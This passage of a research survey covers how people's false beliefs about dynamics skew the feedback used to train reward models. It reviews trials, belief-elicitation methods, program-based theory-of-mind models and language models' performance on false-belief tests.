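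To test this, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one along the same route. All the driving in these clips was legal, and nothing went wrong. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

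People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is more likely to be the more cautious, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

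Both groups saw the same kinds of clips, so the result counts against the idea that people score only the rewards shown in a clip. It doesn't settle whether they judge the decisions made or add the car's future prospects to those rewards, because the faster car also ended up further along the road.

Dandekar and colleagues also asked which beliefs labellers ought to have. They trained agents in a grid with cliffs, using simulated labellers who made different assumptions about how often the agent moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, feedback from labellers who knew this gave an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 from labellers who assumed perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, labellers who knew this produced 7.92, and labellers who expected random moves half the time produced 3.47. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labellers with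 accurate beliefs produced only 1.47, against 3.11 from those who assumed perfect control.

### A randomised trial on slippery ground

A video of a car crash may change how much people care about safety as well as what they think of the car. Shaheen and colleagues tried to keep the goal fixed and change only people's beliefs about dynamics. Their 211 participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who has to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole.

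The researchers calculated good routes for two kinds of ground on each of 20 maps, which had 6 by 12 squares and 12 to 25 holes. Elfie never slips on stable ground, but on slippery ground each square next to a hole carries a one-in-three chance of sliding towards it. Each step loses 1 point, the cookie earns 10 and a fall loses 100. Stepping on a single square beside a hole therefore loses about 33 points on average when the ground is slippery, so a long detour is well worth taking.

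The trial had five steps:

1. Participants saw pictures of dry grass and of ice, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two for the games.
2. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the edge and on a route away from it, and drew some routes themselves. These answers served as a baseline.
3. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two messages. The safe message described stable ground where "cliff edges are completely safe". The danger message described extremely slippery tiles that slope towards the cliffs.
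4. Participants rated the risk of slipping again.
5. They gave three kinds of feedback in random order, on five maps each.

Participants gave comparisons by choosing between two routes, one planned for each kind of ground. They gave corrections by dragging points on a route that Elfie had proposed. In the third game, modelled on an off switch, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped Elfie's plan at that point and forced her to make a new one. Participants never saw her carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the result.

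The researchers scored the feedback by how close the chosen routes were to those for slippery ground:

Y = [d_stable + (125 − d_slippery)] / 2

Here d_stable and d_slippery are the average distances from the participant's routes to the routes for each kind of ground, and 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that follows the perimeter. A high score means cautious feedback.

A mediation analysis then estimates how much of the message's effect passed through the participant's belief. It multiplies the message's effect on the rated risk (a) by the rated risk's effect on the feedback with the message held constant (b). The rest of the message's effect is the direct effect. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the effect through belief.

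| Estimate | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe message on rated risk (a) | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect of rated risk on cautious feedback (b) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the safe message through rated risk (a × b) | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Direct effect of the safe message | −0.48 | −0.66 |

People who read the safe message rated the edge as less risky and gave less cautious feedback, even though Elfie's goal was the same. Rated risk accounted for about 56% of the message's total effect on grass, but only about a third on ice. The difference between grass and ice in the effect through rated risk was not statistically significant.

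The results also did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. This matters because developers might collect several kinds to cancel out errors. *MAVRL* (2026) reports that combining types of feedback compensates for most cases where one type is misleading. But this requires the other types to be sound, and a false belief about the ground would push comparisons, corrections and interventions in the same direction.

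### Belief or compliance

Shaheen and colleagues assigned the messages at random, so they can be confident that the messages changed the feedback, but the reason is less certain. Some participants may have taken a warning about slippery edges as a hint about which routes the researchers wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose.

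Compliance could explain the large direct effect, but so could poor measurement. The belief score came from a single question with five answers, and whatever it missed would show up as a direct effect. Compliance could also inflate the effect that seems to pass through belief, since an obliging participant would call the edge dangerous and avoid it. The study randomised the messages but not the beliefs, so the analysis can't fully rule this out. A stricter test would let participants learn about the ground by moving Elfie around a practice map, without any message, and then pay them according to how well their plans worked.

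About two-thirds of the participants came from university pools and took part for course credit. Nearly all were affiliated with Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. Students are probably not the only people whose beliefs affect their feedback, but the size of the effect could be quite different among professional labellers. Shaheen and colleagues point out that their messages were drastic, while everyday misconceptions may be subtler. They also didn't fit a reward function to the feedback, so we can't know from this trial how wrong a learned reward would have been.

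### Three remedies and their costs

A developer can model the person's beliefs, as Gong and Zhang do. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) extends the approach from ratings to comparisons and tests it with simulated people on tasks including Lunar Lander. People who give feedback don't have to do anything extra, but what the program infers depends on its prior. If the prior makes false beliefs likely, the program may send the walker with vertigo along the edge.

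Another option is to correct the belief before asking for feedback. The trial suggests that a few lines of text can help a lot, at least in a task with a cartoon elf. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them clips of its current behaviour. They warn that the clips must be representative, because a developer could get more lenient feedback by hiding the failures. The developer also has to know the truth, and with a new system they may not. Shaheen and colleagues note that just letting people watch the system may not be enough, because a cautious person can keep stopping it before it does what would prove them wrong.

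Better questions can reduce the need for correction. If two clips end in the same state, false beliefs about what comes next cancel out when someone compares them. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help when someone objects to a risk taken during the clip.

The third remedy is to ask about dynamics separately. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking which of two imagined outcomes is more plausible, instead of which is better. In one of their examples, a program imagines a robot reaching its goal quickly by passing through a wall. A person who is asked which route is better may choose that one, but a person who is asked which is more realistic will probably reject it. The chance of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

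P(1 over 2) = logistic(log T(1) − log T(2))

where T(1) and T(2) are the probabilities that the dynamics model gives to each outcome.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the answers to improve a program's model of the real world. The same question could reveal what a person believes, though they did not test this. If the frightened walker is asked whether a slip or a safe crossing is more plausible, then under the formula the walker will choose the slip with probability p. An observer who knows p can correct for the fear when inferring from the walker's choices how much the walker likes the long path. With p near 0.5, a hundred answers give p to within about 0.05, which leaves an uncertainty of about 1 point in the liking. Halving that uncertainty takes 400 answers. If walkers always name the outcome they think is more likely, the observer learns only whether p is above or below one half. Asking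 for the probability directly would take far fewer questions, provided that people can put a number on what they expect.

Larger problems need far more answers. In small puzzle worlds, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to learn the dynamics as well as they could from 1,000 recorded moves. They reduced this number by starting with a partly trained model and asking mostly about situations where it was uncertain. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons then raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. But all the answers came from a program that knew the real dynamics, rather than from people.

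People can probably judge reliably that a robot can't walk through walls. They are less reliable at predicting the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube, and the frightened walker's answers would train the model to treat safe edges as slippery. Before using such answers, a developer has to decide whether to treat them as evidence about the world or about the person who gave them.

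## Where the candidate misconceptions come from: fixed lists, programs and language models

An observer can infer only the misconceptions that their model can express. In the studies so far, the designers supplied the candidate misconceptions in advance, as a written list, a few adjustable physical parameters or 100 random settings of a game. A person whose mistake is not among them will look clumsy or seem to want something odd.

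### How many ways there are to be wrong

Suppose an observer watches someone move around a grid of 49 squares using four buttons. If the person may be wrong about which square an object is on, there are 49 candidate beliefs, one of them true. If the person may be wrong about what the buttons do, each candidate belief has to specify where every button leads from every square. That makes 196 entries with 49 possibilities each, even if the person never expects a random outcome.

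| What the person may be wrong about | Candidate beliefs |
|---|---|
| Where one object is | 49 |
| Which button goes with which direction, with the same mix-up everywhere | 24 |
| Which direction each button moves, separately for each square | 4¹⁹⁶, about 10¹¹⁸ |
| Which square each button leads to, separately for each square | 49¹⁹⁶, about 10³³¹ |

The last figure is also the number of ways to place 196 different objects on the grid. Seeing which of four buttons someone pressed can at best rule out three-quarters of the candidates, so finding the right location takes at least 3 presses and finding the right dynamics at least 551. In practice it takes far more, because many candidates predict the same press.

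The last row lets each press lead to any square, so it consists mostly of beliefs that hardly anyone holds. Real misconceptions usually follow a pattern, such as "left and right are the wrong way round". An observer who considers only the 24 candidates in the second row would miss a person who thinks the buttons swap only near walls. Writing the candidates as programs would be better, because patterned rules are short and arbitrary ones are long, so the observer can give shorter rules a higher prior probability. Swapping two buttons takes a few symbols, while an arbitrary table of where each press leads takes about 1,100 binary digits.

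### Beliefs written as programs

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose that a theory of mind is like a small programming language. Their example is memo, a language that researchers use to build models of people reasoning about each other. In memo, a `chooses` statement describes an agent's options and how likely each one is, a `wants` statement gives the agent a goal, and a `knows` statement gives the agent the true value of some fact. A `thinks` statement contains a whole model of the world as the agent sees it, which may differ from the model outside the statement.

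This is enough to represent a false belief. In one version of the misleading-packaging task, a sweets box holds a pencil, and a friend who hasn't looked inside has to guess the contents. The programmer writes that the box holds a pencil and, inside the friend's `thinks` statement, that it holds sweets. The friend's guess depends only on that statement, so the program predicts "sweets".

Chandra and colleagues also describe a reduced language, memo-junior, which lacks `thinks` and `observes` (a statement that updates beliefs on evidence). The closest description of the friend in memo-junior is that the friend knows what is in the box, so the model predicts "pencil", as three-year-olds do. The language can still express that one person likes broccoli and another likes crackers, which young children understand before they understand false beliefs. The fit with children's behaviour is suggestive,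 but the designers knew these findings when they chose what to remove.

In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, the misconception comes close to a false rule. Zoe wants to meet Ali, who chooses bars by quality and distance, but she thinks he chooses them by quality and price. Suppose there are two equally good bars, one at distance 1 with a price of 3 and the other at distance 3 with a price of 1. Ali goes to the nearer bar 88% of the time, but Zoe thinks he goes to the cheaper one that often. If meeting him is worth 10 points to her, she will nearly always go to the cheaper bar, and will find him there only 12% of the time. An observer using memo-junior would have to write that Zoe knows where Ali is, so her choice would suggest that she likes the cheaper bar or wants to avoid him.

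A false belief about physical dynamics could take the same form. Chandra and colleagues' version of the food-truck model has one function for where each step leads, and it serves both for the student's plans and for what really happens. To describe someone who has left and right the wrong way round, a programmer could write two functions:

```
def real_step(square, button):
    return square + move[button]

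def believed_step(square, button):
    return square + move[swapped[button]]
```

Here `move` lists the direction of each button, and `swapped` exchanges left and right. The person would plan with `believed_step` inside a `thinks` statement, while `real_step` would determine where each press took them.

The belief that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a curved tube can also be written as a function of a few lines. The function could turn the ball's path by 10 degrees in the first step and by half the previous amount in each later step, for a total of 20 degrees. If the tube was straight, it would not turn the path at all. Chandra and colleagues mention related work in computing education, where researchers represent students' misconceptions about a programming language as altered, runnable versions of that language.

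A more flexible language also makes it easier to write models that make no sense. Chandra and colleagues show how a natural mistake in a general-purpose probabilistic language gives Zoe a nearly 100% chance of meeting Ali, although she doesn't know where he is, because the program treats his location as something she can choose. The memo language rejects such programs before they run. But an observer still has to choose which false rules to try from the countless ones memo allows, and each added rule is another possible alternative to the explanation that the person has unusual tastes.

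### Language models as a source of hypotheses

People usually think of a few beliefs that might explain what they saw, rather than starting from a list of every possible belief, and a language model can do something similar. Chandra and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 the memo manual and a story about Travis, who lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The model wrote a program with the possible campuses, the ways of travelling and a table of how attractive each journey would be. Running it showed that Travis was probably heading for Berkeley or Davis, not nearby Irvine.

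The language model supplied knowledge that a programmer would otherwise have had to enter by hand. However, the program assumes that Travis sees the journeys as the table describes them. If he wrongly believed that flying to Irvine was quick and cheap, the program would draw the wrong conclusion from his ticket about what he wants. A language model can therefore help an observer handle more situations while the observer still assumes that everyone understands the world in the same way.

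Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested a system that divides the work in a similar way:

1. A language model proposes hypotheses about what a person prefers.
2. At each step, it considers what the person can see and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis.
3. Once the person acts, ordinary arithmetic applies Bayes' rule to the estimates.

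In the first study, GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about someone choosing between three restaurants. The person walked to a room where they could see that the Japanese restaurant was closed, then went back and ate at the Chinese one. The system assigned a 48.4% probability to the best explanation, that the person liked Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o assigned the probabilities directly, it gave this explanation 1.2%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the system correctly lowered the explanation's probability to 0.3%.

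A second study compared seven language models on ten routes. With the full method, all seven models' answers correlated with those of an exact Bayesian model. The correlations were at least 0.55, and GPT-4o's was the highest at 0.94. The answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3-70B still correlated with the exact ones when these models applied Bayes' rule themselves. When the researchers asked the models directly for the probabilities, with or without an instruction to think step by step, no model's answers correlated significantly with the exact ones. Doing the final calculation outside the language model helped some of the smaller models most. These comparisons show that the system approximates Bayesian inference, but Gelpí and colleagues had no human data for this task.

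Human data were available for 300 scenarios in which a person searches a flat and an observer has to infer what the person is looking for. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Searcher's belief is true | Searcher's belief is false | Searcher has updated the belief | All goal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
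| An earlier inverse planner with a fine-tuned language model | 77.3 | 68.0 | 30.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 with Gelpí and colleagues' method | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

The method scored well overall but was weak when the searcher had a false belief, which is the case that matters most here. In that case, it was only 4 points better than GPT-4 alone and 21 points worse than the earlier planner.

In the most open-ended test, the system had to work out what a colleague called Alice likes to eat. In three of four scenes, illness or a limited choice kept her from eating what she liked. The system gave a combined probability of 37.1% to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food. The language model judging directly gave them 4.7% and mostly favoured plain or comforting food.

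In all these tests, the hypotheses are about what people like, and any mistakes people make are about facts such as whether a restaurant is open. One could also ask a language model what someone might wrongly believe about how a thing works, have it write each answer as a function like `believed_step`, and score the functions by inverse planning. This would work only if the proposals included the right misconception. If each proposal had an independent 5% chance of being right, 20 proposals would include the right one 64% of the time, and about 60 would be needed to raise that to 95%.

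In practice, a language model's proposals wouldn't be independent, because it tends to repeat familiar ideas. Gelpí and colleagues warn that its hypotheses may be stereotyped. For example, a model trained on physics textbooks might keep proposing a belief in impetus, although that belief explained few of the students' pendulum drawings.

### Choosing which belief to mention

An observer may infer many of a person's beliefs, but only a few are worth mentioning. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, 2024) built a system that judges statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". A language model translates the statement into logic, and inverse planning calculates the probability that it is true from the player's moves. The results correlated at 0.92 with the ratings of 100 people.

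The system can attribute only beliefs that are true or false of a single state of the game. The rule that a key opens only doors of its own colour is part of the game's dynamics. If a player carried a red key to a blue door because she thought any key would open it, the system could not express her mistake. It could only revise its estimate of her goal or of what the boxes contained.

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* studies which of several plausible statements people would choose. 41 people watched a player search boxes for keys, then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs. Their rankings correlated at 0.81 with a statement's causal relevance, compared with 0.43 for how informative it would be to a listener and 0.36 for how probable it was. A belief is causally relevant if the player would probably act as observed with it and differently without it. The measure also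 adjusts for how expected the belief was.

The same measure could apply to beliefs about dynamics. If the frightened walker did not believe the edge was slippery, the chance of taking the long path would fall from 99.8% to 1.8%. The walker also correctly believes that the short path is open, but would still take the long path without that belief. So the measure would favour mentioning the belief about the slippery edge, if somebody had included it among the statements.

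Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, start from what a person has encountered, in what order, and how credible the sources were. Their model generates possible accounts of the person's beliefs one at a time and gives each a score f between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the behaviour. One way to calculate the overall confidence after several attempts is

C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

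If fear and a liking for long walks each score 0.9 as explanations of a detour, C is 0.99. Gurney and Marsella point out that a C this high means the behaviour makes sense, but doesn't show that the chosen explanation is right.

Their model describes beliefs about particular objects and situations, and they distinguish it from models of how an environment changes. But tracking what someone has encountered could also help an observer infer which false rules they believe. For example, an observer who knew that the walker had just read a warning about slippery edges would know which misconception to try first.

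### How language models do on false-belief tests

A language model that proposes beliefs that other people might hold should at least be able to follow a story about someone who is mistaken. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the most advanced models match people on many tests of theory of mind, but simple changes to the format can make them fail. Even when they correctly predict something about another person, they don't always act on it.

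In one test, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to work out what she thinks is inside. The best-known alteration, from 2023, makes the bag transparent so that she can see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 often passed tests of the original kind but failed the altered version. The model had apparently learned the usual answer to this kind of story without keeping track of what the woman could see.

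In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with the same kinds of alteration, in case models had seen the published ones in training. They found that newer models, trained to reason before answering, coped better with changes to the stories and to the wording of the prompts. They attribute this to the models finding the correct answer more reliably, and doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally new way.

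High scores can also come from learning how a test is built. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small models on stories in which objects change places. The hardest questions have four levels, such as where Anne thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks the object is. A model with half a billion parameters, trained only on simpler questions, improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on these. GPT-4o scored 46.2% without this training. After training, models with up to 3 billion parameters gave much shorter answers with little meaningful reasoning, while those with 7 billion still worked through who believed what.

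Rewriting the stories as natural prose with added detail lowered the scores again. On another set of questions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 93.3% when the stories were bare lists of events to 72.6% when they were rewritten. The larger models trained in the same way lost between 15 and 19 points. GPT-4o lost only 5 points, but it started at 67.3%.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public weights on 192 short passages about a moved object. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Most of these models are small and several are a few years old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief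 when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the…" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the…".

Other evidence suggests that some models do represent what a character believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of two 7-billion-parameter models, in which simple classifiers could identify both the character's belief and what was actually true from the models' internal activity. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-5 adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents in rock-paper-scissors and did better than people.

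None of these studies describes a test in which the character is wrong about dynamics. The altered popcorn story suggests how to write one, because seeing into a transparent container corrects a false belief about its contents but not one about how things work. The transparent-cup version of the infant experiment would work well as a written story in which Maya can see that her red cup is empty and her green one is full of marbles, but thinks that being red makes a cup rattle.

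The story should not state the character's belief that redness makes cups rattle, since a model could then answer by repeating it. Instead, she could choose the empty red cup several times when she wants to make a noise, either because she holds this belief or because she likes red. The model would then predict which cup she will shake when a baby is asleep in the room and she wants to stay quiet. She will choose the red cup again if she likes red, but if she thinks redness makes cups rattle, she will shake the green cup, which does rattle, and wake the baby.
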